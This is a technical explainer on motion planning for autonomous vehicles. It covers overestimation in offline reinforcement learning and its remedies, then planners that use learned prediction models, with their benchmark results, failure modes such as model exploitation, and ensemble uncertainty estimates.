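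Suppose every recorded driver waited behind the van when an oncoming car was close. Unlike the value of waiting, the value of pulling out is then a guess with no data to support it. If that guess is too high, it raises the training target for the previous action, so driving up to the van at speed is overvalued too.

Methods that train a policy network (the actor) alongside the value network (the critic) have the same problem, even without an explicit maximum. According to *SMAC* (2026), the actor can choose an unseen action for the target, and if the critic overestimates that action, training pushes the actor further towards it.

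### Five worthless actions

In a simple example, every state offers five actions and none ever earns a reward, so every true value is 0. The network's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the five has an expected value of about 1.16. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target is therefore too high by about 1.10 on average.

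Now suppose that each round of training adds new errors of the same size to the values from the round before. The average bias $b_k$ after $k$ rounds follows

$$b_{k+1}=0.95\,(b_k+1.163),\qquad b_0=0.$$

The overestimate reaches 8.9 after ten rounds and 20.4 after fifty, and it levels off at $0.95\times1.163/0.05\approx22.1$. For comparison, if the reward per step were at most 1, no true value could exceed 20.

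The figure of 22 depends on the assumptions. If errors entered only once and every later update were exact, discounting would shrink the bias to zero. If the network overestimated all five actions by the same amount, taking the maximum would add no further bias. Real networks fall in between, because their errors on similar actions are related. The bias also grows with the number of actions. For 4,096 independent errors, the expected maximum is about 3.6. One of the driving models described below chooses among that many trajectories, though neighbouring trajectories would share much of their error.

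### Why a fixed log leaves the error in place

An agent that learns by trial and error also overestimates some actions, but it can correct these errors by trying them. If the action that looks best earns no reward, the agent lowers its estimate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore tolerate optimistic estimates of untried actions.

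Offline training can use the value of an untried action in the targets for other actions, but no recorded transition provides a target for the untried action itself. Longer training therefore repeats an overestimate of that value. More recordings help only if some contain the missing action in a similar situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the lack of exploration also limits how good the policy can become, because the policy cannot look for more rewarding behaviour outside the data.

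### Keeping the policy near the data

The most direct remedy limits how far the learned policy $\pi$ may move from the recorded drivers' policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log, $d$ measures the difference between two policies and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Many implementations add a weighted behaviour-cloning loss to the objective instead of enforcing the hard limit.

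Keeping the policy close to the drivers' behaviour limits how much it can improve on them. A small $\epsilon$ produces a near-clone that keeps most of their faults, while a large $\epsilon$ lets the policy reach actions whose values are guesses. Some methods also need an explicit model of $\pi_\beta$, which they must learn from the log. Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, warn that such a model often fits poorly when the data mix several kinds of behaviour.

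### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates instead. It trains the Q-function to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}(Q),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smooth maximum, so minimising it lowers the largest values most. Suppose an untried action has an estimated value of 3, and the recorded action and three others have 0. The untried action then receives 83% of the downward pressure and each of the others about 4%. The second expectation pushes the recorded action back up.

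CQL deliberately underestimates the value of actions outside the data, so it can lower the value of a manoeuvre that is merely rare along with that of a dangerous one. *RankQ* (2026) adds that CQL favours all recorded actions equally over the policy's own, which is harmful when many of the recordings are failures. A log of careful human driving contains few failures, but the same preference still keeps the policy close to imitating the recorded driving.

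### Using only recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking for the value of an untried action during training. It replaces the maximum with a state value $V(s')$, so the target becomes $r+\gamma V(s')$, and it fits $V$ to the values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\eta-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

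When $\eta=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\eta$ approaches 1, $V$ moves towards the value of the best one. If half the drivers took an action worth 0 and half took one worth 10, $V$ is 5 at $\eta=0.5$ and 9 at $\eta=0.9$. *DRIVE* (2026), which applies the method to bidding for online advertising, calls this an implicit maximisation over the actions in the data. In the standard version, the policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

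The policy loses the chance to find an action much better than any the drivers took in similar situations. A driving log almost never contains the same state twice, so the method can compare two actions only if the network represents their scenes as similar. If one driver pulled out ahead of a slow oncoming car and another waited for a fast one, a network that does not distinguish the two speeds will rate the first driver's decision as better.

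### Learning a model and penalising its uncertainty

Model-based methods use the log to learn how states change, then train the policy on drives that the learned model generates. These drives can include untried actions, but the model may predict their outcomes badly. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

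where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. MOReL, from the same year, trains several models $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and measures their largest disagreement,

$$\operatorname{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert_2^2 .$$

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the generated drive ends with a large loss. UMBRELLA, a driving planner, also uses a model learned offline and accounts for the model's uncertainty.

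These penalties work only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Models trained on the same log can make the same mistake, which keeps the penalty small. Zhan and colleagues point out that a planner that strictly avoids unfamiliar actions can also miss good ones, because a model may predict well in a thinly covered region if the pattern there is simple. Their planner samples actions more widely and discards the generated trajectories on which the models disagree too much.

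### Comparisons with cloning on logged driving

The most favourable result for offline reinforcement learning is in *From Imitation to Optimization* by Guillen-Perez (2025), an independent researcher. He trained a cloned policy and a CQL policy with the same network design on about 200,000 nine-second scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. He then ran both in closed loop on 1,000 held-out scenarios. The CQL policy had a success rate of 54.4% and a collision rate of 4.1%, compared with 17.3% and 31.1% for the cloned policy.

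The gap is large partly because the cloned policy is a weak baseline. It sometimes drove in circles, even though both policies received ten points along the route the human later drove. At least 41% of the CQL policy's drives ended without success, a collision or a road departure. The paper does not state whether other traffic reacted to the ego vehicle, which makes the collision rates harder to interpret.

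The same author's *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) shows how much CQL's performance depends on how the training data is sampled. A CQL policy trained on uniformly sampled Waymo data collided in 16.0% of closed-loop tests. The rate fell to 5.5% when training drew more often on moments where five behavior-cloned policies disagreed on the action.

Selim and colleagues compared against a much stronger baseline. They trained a diffusion policy on nuPlan logs by cloning, then with offline reinforcement learning, using the same network and data. Each action was a 3.2-second trajectory. The data also included 12,108 artificial recovery examples, in which the team shifted the car off its recorded path and steered it back over two seconds. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 on three sets of nuPlan scenarios.

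| Scenarios | Traffic | Cloning | Offline RL | Offline RL with interaction constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Log replay | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Test14-Hard | Log replay | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Test14-Hard | Reactive | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Test14-Random | Log replay | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Test14-Random | Reactive | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

Plain offline reinforcement learning scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher than cloning in reactive traffic, but lower in two of the three log-replay tests. Each score is an average over ten training checkpoints, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.1 points. Those deviations do not measure how much scores would vary between training runs, so most of the differences between the two methods are too small to rely on.

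The last column adds a remedy designed for traffic. A plan can be common in the log and still be unusual in combination with what the other drivers did. Drivers often go around stopped vans, but rarely while an oncoming car keeps its speed. The team measures this mismatch as

$$\Delta_I=\log\frac{p(y\mid s,a_{\text{log}})}{p(y\mid s,a_{\text{new}})},$$

where $y$ is the recorded motion of the other road users, $a_{\text{log}}$ is the recorded plan and $a_{\text{new}}$ is the policy's plan. Training penalises a large $\Delta_I$. To estimate it, the team trains one classifier to tell recorded plans from the policy's plans, and another that also sees the traffic. The difference between their scores isolates the interaction, so the method never has to predict how anyone would respond.

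This also means that a plan can incur a penalty for relying on other drivers to make room, even if they normally would, when the recorded drivers did not. On InterPlan, a set of harder interactive scenarios, the constrained policy had the best overall score of the five planners compared (62.7, against 61.8 for the next best) and the best score in scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians. But when it had to edge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8, compared with 73.0 for the best planner. Excess caution would explain that result, but the team did not report the cloned version's score on InterPlan, so another part of the design could be the cause.

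A critic can also be used more narrowly, to choose among a planner's trajectories. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) trained an IQL critic on a balanced mixture of human drives and trajectories from an existing diffusion planner. A faster copy of that planner generates several trajectories, and the critic picks one. In closed-loop nuPlan tests, the system drove about as well as the original planner and cut computing time from 101 to 18 milliseconds.

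### Learning from simulated crashes

Human driving logs contain almost no crashes, so Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, generated crashes by running imitation policies with added random noise in a simulator that renders camera views from real drives. They then trained a model on the resulting fixed dataset to choose among 4,096 trajectories. To keep the model from copying the crashes, a cloning term pulls it towards a path interpolated from the human's recorded drive.

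In 20 closed-loop scenes with a sudden hazard, the model collided in 29.9% of episodes, compared with 38.2% for a version trained only with the cloning term. In ordinary scenes, the model collided in 51.1% of episodes and the cloning-only version in 66.4%, so even the better model was far from usable. A version trained by reinforcement learning without the cloning term collided in 87.3% of the hazard episodes and completed an average of only 21.6% of the route in ordinary scenes. The researchers attribute this poor performance to overvalued actions. Their explanation fits the mechanism, but they did not compare the critic's estimates with the returns the car actually obtained.

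The choice of training data also affected the results. A model trained on a mix of mildly noisy driving and random actions completed 72.0% of the average route but collided in 74.7% of hazard episodes. The researchers suggest that the critic assigned a high value to driving straight on because most of the alternatives in the data were random swerves.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Even perfect value estimates can produce bad driving if the reward omits something important. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward for CARLA that gives points for speed up to a desired limit and subtracts points for leaving the lane centre and for sideways acceleration. The car loses 100 points for a collision or for leaving the road and, to discourage needless stops, 1 point per step if it stands still with more than ten metres free ahead. The reward has no term for traffic lights,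 so a car at the front of the queue at a red light would lose points for waiting and none for driving through, unless it hit something.

The size of a penalty also sets how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that pulling out around the van earns 2,500 points over the rest of a fixed-length episode, waiting earns 2,000, and a crash ends the episode with a loss of 100. If $p$ is the probability of a crash, pulling out has the higher expected reward whenever

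$$2500(1-p)-100p>2000,$$

which holds for any crash risk below 19%. Lowering that threshold to one in 100,000 would take a penalty of about 50 million. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend this kind of check in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which also warns that rewards added to guide learning can change which behaviour scores best.

Guo and colleagues argue that even a penalty of 100, set among small everyday rewards, can destabilise offline training and lead to overestimated values. Guillen-Perez avoided extreme values by using a hyperbolic tangent to keep the whole reward between −1 and 1. This makes training steadier but gives very bad outcomes nearly the same reward. With his scaling, a weighted sum of −30 gives a reward of −0.995 and a sum of −60 gives −1.000. His safety term covers only the time to collision with a vehicle ahead, and the reward has no separate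 term for a crash.

Noguchi and Yamamoto varied the penalty for a crash or for leaving the road or route, and kept everything else fixed. With penalties of 5, 10 and 20 points, the collision rates in hazard scenes were 46.2%, 28.1% and 37.2%. The largest penalty also reduced average route completion in ordinary scenes from 46.5% to 34.5%. The researchers conclude that it made the policy too conservative, but caution alone would not explain the additional collisions. Those could be due to unstable training, or to chance, since there were only 20 hazard scenes.

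## How a planner uses a learned prediction model

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning train a network to choose the ego vehicle's action, whereas a planner with a prediction model chooses the action by comparing possible plans in every cycle.

### One planning cycle

The cycle starts with scene encoding, which turns recent motion and map data into lists of numbers that a network can process. *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) encodes the ego vehicle, ten nearby road users and 50 map elements such as lanes and crossings. One network condenses two seconds of each road user's motion into 256 numbers, and another condenses each map element into a list of the same length. A Transformer, another type of network, then updates all 61 lists, and each update can draw on information from the other lists. The numbers for an oncoming car can then reflect, for example, that a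 van narrows the road ahead of it.

Next, the planner generates candidate trajectories, typically by combining a few paths along the lanes with a few target speeds. The prediction model outputs several possible futures with probabilities, each usually covering all nearby road users. If ten road users had three possible trajectories each, combining them freely would give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ futures, and in many of them road users would pass through one another. A joint prediction model instead outputs a few futures in which the trajectories are consistent with each other.

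The planner computes a cost for each pair of candidate and future, and picks the candidate with the lowest expected cost:

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,J(\tau,\hat y_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the future $\hat y_k$. With ego-conditioned prediction, both $p_k$ and $\hat y_k$ also depend on $\tau$, because the model makes a separate forecast for each candidate. The car drives the first part of the chosen trajectory, often only a tenth of a second, and the cycle starts again with new observations.

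This replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and starts to brake at 3 m/s², while the model predicts that it will keep its speed. The forecast is wrong by 1.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second, by 1.5 metres after one second and by 13.5 metres after three. But the ego vehicle follows its plan for only a tenth of a second before it observes the other car's true position and lower speed, and the next forecast starts from those values.

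Replanning doesn't help if the model repeats the same error in every cycle. A model that wrongly predicts that the oncoming car will yield may keep predicting this until the ego vehicle is in its path. The correction can also come too late. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle that appears closer than that.

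### A neighbour that may cut in

Suppose a car in the next lane may cut in ahead of the ego vehicle with probability $p$. The planner has three candidates, and the cost function gives these values:

| Ego plan | Cost if the neighbour cuts in | Cost if it stays in its lane | Expected cost | Expected cost at $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100 | 0 | $100p$ | 30 |
| Brake gently | 5 | 2 | $2+3p$ | 2.9 |
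| Brake hard | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At $p=0.3$, gentle braking is best by a wide margin. Keeping speed has the lowest expected cost only when $100p<2+3p$, which means $p$ below about 0.02. Hard braking is never the best option here because gentle braking costs less in both outcomes. If the gap were so tight that gentle braking cost 50 when the neighbour cut in, hard braking would be better than gentle braking for any $p$ above 0.125.

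The choice therefore depends on whether the model's probabilities are calibrated for rare events. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time. If the model predicts a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.3, the planner still brakes gently. But if it predicts 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05, the planner keeps its speed at a true expected cost of 5, compared with 2.15 for gentle braking.

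Calibration at this level is hard to check. Among 400 similar scenes, a true rate of 1% would produce about four cut-ins and a rate of 2% about eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A common measure of prediction accuracy, the displacement error of whichever predicted trajectory is closest to the actual one, does not take the predicted probabilities into account. A more realistic cost for a crash makes the problem harder. If a cut-in at full speed were assigned a cost of 10,000 instead of 100, the planner would have to brake for any probability above about one in 5,000.

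### PDM-Closed: a simple forecast with simulated candidates

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts. PDM-Closed shows how well the rest of the cycle can work with a very crude forecast. It takes a detailed map, a route, and the position, heading and speed of every nearby object, and it outputs an eight-second trajectory.

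The forecast is that every road user will keep its current speed and heading. To generate candidates, the planner finds the centreline of the lanes along its route and applies the Intelligent Driver Model, the same car-following formula that drives the reactive traffic in nuPlan:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^{*}/s)^{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the current speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead, $s^{*}$ the safety margin, $a$ the acceleration limit and $\delta$ a fixed exponent. On an empty road, a slow car accelerates at nearly $a$. The acceleration falls towards zero as the car approaches its target speed, and turns into braking when the gap gets too small. Combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions (on the centreline and one metre to either side) gives 15 candidates.

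The planner then simulates four seconds of each candidate with the same type of controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses, so it scores the path the car would actually drive. The score rewards progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. If even the best candidate leads to a predicted collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop.

In the cut-in example, this forecast assigns zero probability to a cut-in while the neighbour drives parallel to the ego vehicle. Once the neighbour turns three degrees towards the ego lane at 10 m/s, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second, so the forecast shows it crossing a 1.5-metre gap in about three seconds. Frequent replanning makes up for the lack of earlier warning if three seconds is enough time to react. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecast completely, the score in reactive traffic fell only from 92 to 86.

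PDM-Closed's main weakness is its narrow range of candidates, since it does not change lanes and considers nothing more than a metre from the centreline. If the stopped van blocks its lane exactly up to the centreline, a car 1.9 metres wide could pass with only five centimetres to spare, so the planner would probably wait behind the van indefinitely. PDM-Closed also depends on an accurate map and accurate perception. Its high benchmark score is partly due to its scoring rule, which closely resembles nuPlan's own.

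### DTPP: a tree of plans with separate forecasts

PDM-Closed uses the same forecast for every candidate trajectory, so it cannot represent a driver who slows down because the ego vehicle pulled out. DTPP makes a separate forecast for each candidate, conditioned on the ego vehicle's motion in that candidate. It takes the encoded scene and the lane paths along the route as input, and outputs a trajectory for the first three seconds, chosen by also considering the five seconds that follow.

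The planner generates up to 30 segments for the first three seconds. Each follows one of three lane paths, with a speed that changes smoothly from the current value to a target. The network forecasts how traffic will respond to each segment, a cost model scores the results, and the planner keeps the best five. It then extends each of these to the eighth second in six different ways, and forecasts and scores the results again. The best first segment is the one with the lowest total cost when combined with its best continuation.

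Many earlier ego-conditioned models encoded the ego plan as part of the scene, so they had to encode the scene again for every candidate. DTPP encodes the scene once and adds the ego plans only when it generates forecasts, which it does for all candidates at once. This reduced planning time from about 600 to 98 milliseconds. The forecast for any moment also depends only on the ego plan up to that moment. Otherwise, a forecast could show another driver reacting at second two to a manoeuvre the ego vehicle makes at second five.

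The cost of a candidate is a weighted sum of ten features, averaged over time:

$$c=\frac{1}{t_F-t_0}\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_F}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\omega_j f_j(t).$$

Four features describe the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A fifth measures closeness to other road users as $\sum_i e^{-0.2d_i^2}$, where $d_i$ is the distance to road user $i$ in metres. A single road user contributes 0.82 at one metre, 0.17 at three metres and 0.007 at five. The network learns the other five from relative positions, headings and speeds, so they have no meaning fixed in advance. The network also sets the weights $\omega_j$ separately for each scene.

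Training turns the costs into probabilities,

$$P(\tau_m)=\frac{e^{-c_m}}{\sum_n e^{-c_n}},$$

and adjusts the networks to make the candidate closest to the human's plan more probable. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from observed behaviour.

Training is limited because the log shows how traffic responded to only one plan, the one the human drove. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the recorded traffic only with the forecast for the candidate plan closest to the human's. The other forecasts get feedback only through the cost training, which favours forecasts that make the human's plan look best. It would favour predicting a crash after a plan the human avoided, even if the other driver would really have braked. DTPP also predicts only one future for each plan and leaves forecasts with several weighted futures to later work.

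### DIPP and GameFormer: a joint forecast refined by optimisation

DIPP, an earlier planner by the same first author, starts from a single plan and adjusts it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, give its network two seconds of motion for the ego vehicle and its ten nearest neighbours, together with nearby lanes, crossings and signals. The network outputs three joint futures with probabilities, each of which includes an initial plan for the ego vehicle. An optimiser takes the most probable future $\hat y$ and adjusts the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering $u$ over the next five seconds to solve

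$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \frac12\sum_i\big\lVert\omega_i\,c_i(u,\hat y)\big\rVert^{2}.$$

The terms $c_i$ measure the difference from the speed limit, harsh acceleration and steering, and the distance and angle from the lane centre. A red-light term measures how far the car has gone past the stop line. The safety term is zero when the nearest relevant road user is beyond a minimum distance, and otherwise equals the shortfall in metres.

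The optimiser uses the Gauss-Newton method. It approximates each cost term by a straight line around the current plan, calculates which change in the controls would minimise the sum, and makes part of that change. It repeats this up to 50 times. Because every step is differentiable, training can adjust both the forecasts and most of the weights to bring the final trajectory closer to the human's.

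The weights for safety and red lights stay fixed at 10, while the learned weight for speed is 0.055. Because the formula squares each weighted term, being one metre too close at a single checked moment adds the same penalty as being 1 m/s below the speed limit at 33,000 moments. A plan has only 50 time steps, so safety dominates in practice, although the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

DIPP needed 1.78 seconds to compute a plan on a desktop processor, while the simulation required a new one every 0.1 seconds, though its developers describe the software as an unoptimised prototype. The method also depends heavily on a good initial plan, because it only searches for improvements close to that plan. Replacing the network's initial plan with one that had no steering or acceleration raised the failure rate in 100 closed-loop scenes from 5% to 17%. Another weakness is that the forecast is made for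 a future in which the ego vehicle follows its initial plan, and it isn't updated even if the optimiser changes that plan considerably.

Huang, Liu and Lv (2023), in *GameFormer*, tried to improve the joint forecast with level-$k$ reasoning, an idea from game theory. Their network again takes recent motion and map data as input, and it outputs several joint futures and a plan for the ego vehicle. At level 0, it forecasts each road user without considering what the others will do. At level 1, it forecasts how each will respond to the others' level-0 forecasts, and so on.

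Strict level-$k$ reasoning can fail to settle. At the stopped van, both drivers might go at level 0. At level 1, each responds to the other going, so both wait, and at level 2 both go again. GameFormer counters this by training every level to match what people in the log did. It also penalises trajectories that come close to those of other road users at the level below. In an open-loop test, the collision rate of its plans fell from 3.8% with level 0 alone to 2.0% with four further levels, then rose slightly with more.

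GameFormer can pass its plan and forecast to the same kind of optimiser that DIPP uses. In closed-loop tests with replayed traffic, adding the optimiser raised GameFormer's success rate from 73% to 95% and DIPP's from 68% to 92%. The optimiser therefore improved reliability much more than switching from DIPP's forecasts to GameFormer's did. But the optimiser still works from a fixed forecast, which doesn't respond to changes in the plan.

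### Deep Imitative Models: planning with a model of the expert

Deep Imitative Models have no explicit forecast of other road users. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a network on 25 hours of driving in CARLA to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive any given four-second trajectory. The inputs $\phi$ are lidar data, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. If $q(s\mid\phi)$ is the estimated probability density of a trajectory $s$, the planner outputs

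$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\ \big[\log q(s\mid\phi)+\log p(\mathcal{G}\mid s,\phi)\big].$$

The second term is high for trajectories that reach the goal $\mathcal{G}$, such as a point on the route. The planner searches for the best trajectory by repeatedly adjusting a candidate in the direction that increases the sum, then drives the first part and replans. If one trajectory is 148 times less likely than another under the expert model, its first term is about five points lower, because $\log 148\approx5$. Its second term must then be at least five points higher for its sum to match the other's.

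This lets the planner ignore bad directions to some extent. In one experiment, the researchers placed the route points on the wrong side of the road and reduced the weight of the goal. In the town where it had trained, the car completed all ten drives and spent about 0.3% of the time in the wrong lane. In a new town, it completed seven of ten and spent about 3% of the time in the wrong lane.

The weakness of this approach is that the plan depends entirely on the estimated density. Other traffic affects the plan only through what the network has learned about how experts drive around it, so an engineer has no explicit prediction of the oncoming car's motion to check. The density may be wrong in an unfamiliar scene, and there is no separate collision check unless someone adds one. In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis,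 Chen and colleagues (2022) also criticise the goal term, since reaching a set point is neither necessary nor sufficient for good driving. For example, a car may have to leave its route to avoid an obstacle.

A newer design includes the traffic in the learned distribution. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained a diffusion model to generate trajectories for the ego vehicle and its neighbours together. If $q(x)$ is the learned distribution over these joint trajectories, their planner aims to sample from

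$$p(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)},$$

where $E$ is a penalty that the user can choose after training, such as the deviation from a target speed, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Taking logarithms gives the same structure as before, with the learned density in one term and the user's requirements in the other.

### How the designs simplify the expected cost

None of the four original designs computes the full sum over possible futures.

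| Design | Ego plans | Forecast of other traffic | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 15 candidates | One, the same for every plan | Hand-written score |
| DTPP | Up to 30 candidates per stage | One for each plan | Cost with learned features and weights |
| DIPP, and GameFormer with the optimiser | One plan, adjusted repeatedly | The most probable of several | Hand-written cost terms, mostly learned weights |
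| Deep Imitative Models | A trajectory adjusted repeatedly | None | Similarity to the expert, and the goal |

Using only the most probable future can lead to a bad choice. In the cut-in example with $p=0.3$, the neighbour will most probably stay in its lane. A planner that considers only this future compares costs of 0, 2 and 8, and keeps its speed. But keeping speed has an expected cost of 30, about ten times that of gentle braking. This planner would not brake until the probability of a cut-in passed 0.5.

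Training the forecast and the planner together can partly correct for this. Human drivers slow down for dangers that probably won't materialise, and DIPP's training adjusts the forecast so that the final plan resembles the human's. The network can therefore learn to predict a possible danger as though it were the most likely outcome. In one scene, DIPP predicted that a cyclist would move in front of the ego vehicle, and the planner slowed down. The cyclist didn't move in front, but the human driver had slowed down too. But such a forecast mixes how likely an event is with how much it matters, so an engineer can't treat it simply as a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

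### The argument that planning is more robust

GameFormer (Huang et al.) states that planning with a learned prediction model is "believed to be more interpretable and robust" than learning a policy directly, and cites earlier planners, including DIPP, in support. The robustness claim depends on the premises that traffic dynamics generalise better than actions, that a planner can reject unsafe candidates, and that new constraints need no retraining.

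Learned traffic dynamics should generalise better than a learned policy. A driving log records one careful driver in the ego vehicle but many different drivers around it, so it contains more varied examples for a prediction model than for a policy. Policy-induced shift should also matter less. If the ego vehicle drifts half a metre from the lane centre, its own position is unusual, but an oncoming car still moves normally.

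This assumes that the drift barely affects the prediction model's inputs. However, DIPP and GameFormer both describe the scene relative to the ego vehicle and use its recent motion as an input, so an unusual position could also disturb their forecasts. The argument also assumes that other drivers' behaviour depends little on the ego vehicle, or that the model has learned how they respond. Using a prediction model offers no clear protection against novel-scene shift either, since an unfamiliar type of junction is new to both the policy and the prediction model. Francis and colleagues favour modular systems, but describe the idea that these systems generalise better as an intuition.

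The DIPP experiments provide some evidence that learned forecasts help a planner. Huang and colleagues trained an imitation network to output both an ego trajectory and forecasts of the traffic, and had the car follow that trajectory directly. The network failed in all 100 closed-loop scenes. A planner that assumed other road users would keep a constant speed and turn rate failed in 19, and DIPP with its learned forecasts failed in 5. Most of the improvement over the imitation network therefore came from other parts of the planner, including explicit penalties for leaving the lane. These penalties matter because 58 of the imitation network's failures were departures from the route. The traffic replayed recorded motion, so the test could not show whether the forecasts remained accurate when other drivers had to respond to an unusual plan.

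A planner with several candidates can reject an unsafe one and choose another, whereas a policy with a single output has no alternative if that output is dangerous. This helps only if at least one candidate is safe and useful. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, show a scene in which the ego vehicle has to change lanes several times to reach its goal. They drew 15 proposals from each of four learning-based planners, and none included a lane change.

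It also assumes that the forecast shows the danger and that the cost function penalises it. In another scene from the same study, DTPP collided with a pedestrian when the researchers gave it the pedestrian's true future motion, but avoided the collision when it used its own inaccurate forecast. DTPP learned its cost function together with its own forecasts, so the cost function may not work properly with others, which could explain the collision.

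When a planner picks the candidate plan with the best estimated score, it also favours plans whose danger the model underestimates. The same selection effect makes offline reinforcement learning overvalue untried actions. But the planner doesn't train on these estimates, so the error doesn't build up from one update to the next.

An experiment with Deep Imitative Models directly supports the premise about new constraints. Rhinehart and colleagues added a penalty for simulated potholes, which were absent from the training data, without retraining the network. In the training town, the car hit 10 of 230 potholes, compared with 177 without the penalty. In the new town, it hit 35 of 154, compared with 82. But successful drives fell from ten out of ten to nine in the training town and seven in the new one, and the car spent more time in the opposite lane. Ten drives per town are too few to measure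 the drop in success precisely, but some drop is plausible because the penalty pushes the car towards trajectories that the expert rarely drove.

A new constraint must also refer to something the planner represents. An engineer can lower the speed limit in PDM-Closed by changing one number, but a rule about obeying a police officer's hand signals would first require a system that recognises those signals. Even a simple new rule can make the forecasts less accurate if it changes how other drivers behave. For example, if a new rule doubles the planner's usual following distance, a prediction model trained on ordinary gaps may underestimate how often other drivers cut in.

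## Planning when the prediction model may be wrong

Researchers usually judge a motion prediction model by its average error on recorded traffic. A planner uses the same model to compare many ego trajectories, most of which nobody drove, and acts on the one with the best predicted score. A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad plan if its few large errors give dangerous trajectories good scores.

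### Model exploitation

This failure is usually called model exploitation. A low predicted cost alone doesn't show whether a trajectory is good or the model underestimates its danger.

Suppose that slowing behind the stopped van has a true cost of 2, and the model estimates it exactly because many human drivers did it. Every other candidate is dangerous and has a true cost of 10. Human drivers avoided these, so the model's cost estimates for them have errors, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Each dangerous candidate has a 0.4% chance of getting a lower estimated cost than slowing down. The chance that at least one does is about 6% with 15 dangerous candidates and about 98% with 1,000. With the same model, the planner nearly always picks a dangerous plan when it searches more thoroughly. In practice the risk grows more slowly with the number of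 candidates, because similar trajectories share much of their error.

DIPP and Deep Imitative Models search by repeatedly adjusting a trajectory in the direction that improves its score. Near the recorded driving, a higher score mostly reflects a better plan. Further away, the score may improve only because the model's error is growing.

One defence is to consider fewer plans. PDM-Closed compares only 15 candidates, so it has few chances to choose a plan that looks good only because of a prediction error, but the small number also causes its trouble with obstacles. Another defence is to estimate where the model is unreliable and steer the planner away from plans that depend on its predictions there.

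### Using disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with different random starting weights, and often on different random samples of the log. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently where data are scarce, so their disagreement gives a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Disagreement between models is a better warning sign for rare events than for absent ones. A common method trains each model on a random sample of the log, drawn with repeats and as large as the log, so each recording has about a 63% chance of being included. If the log contains a single recording of a strange manoeuvre, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of three models trained on it and at least one did not. If the log contains no such recording, any disagreement has to come from differences in how the networks extrapolate.

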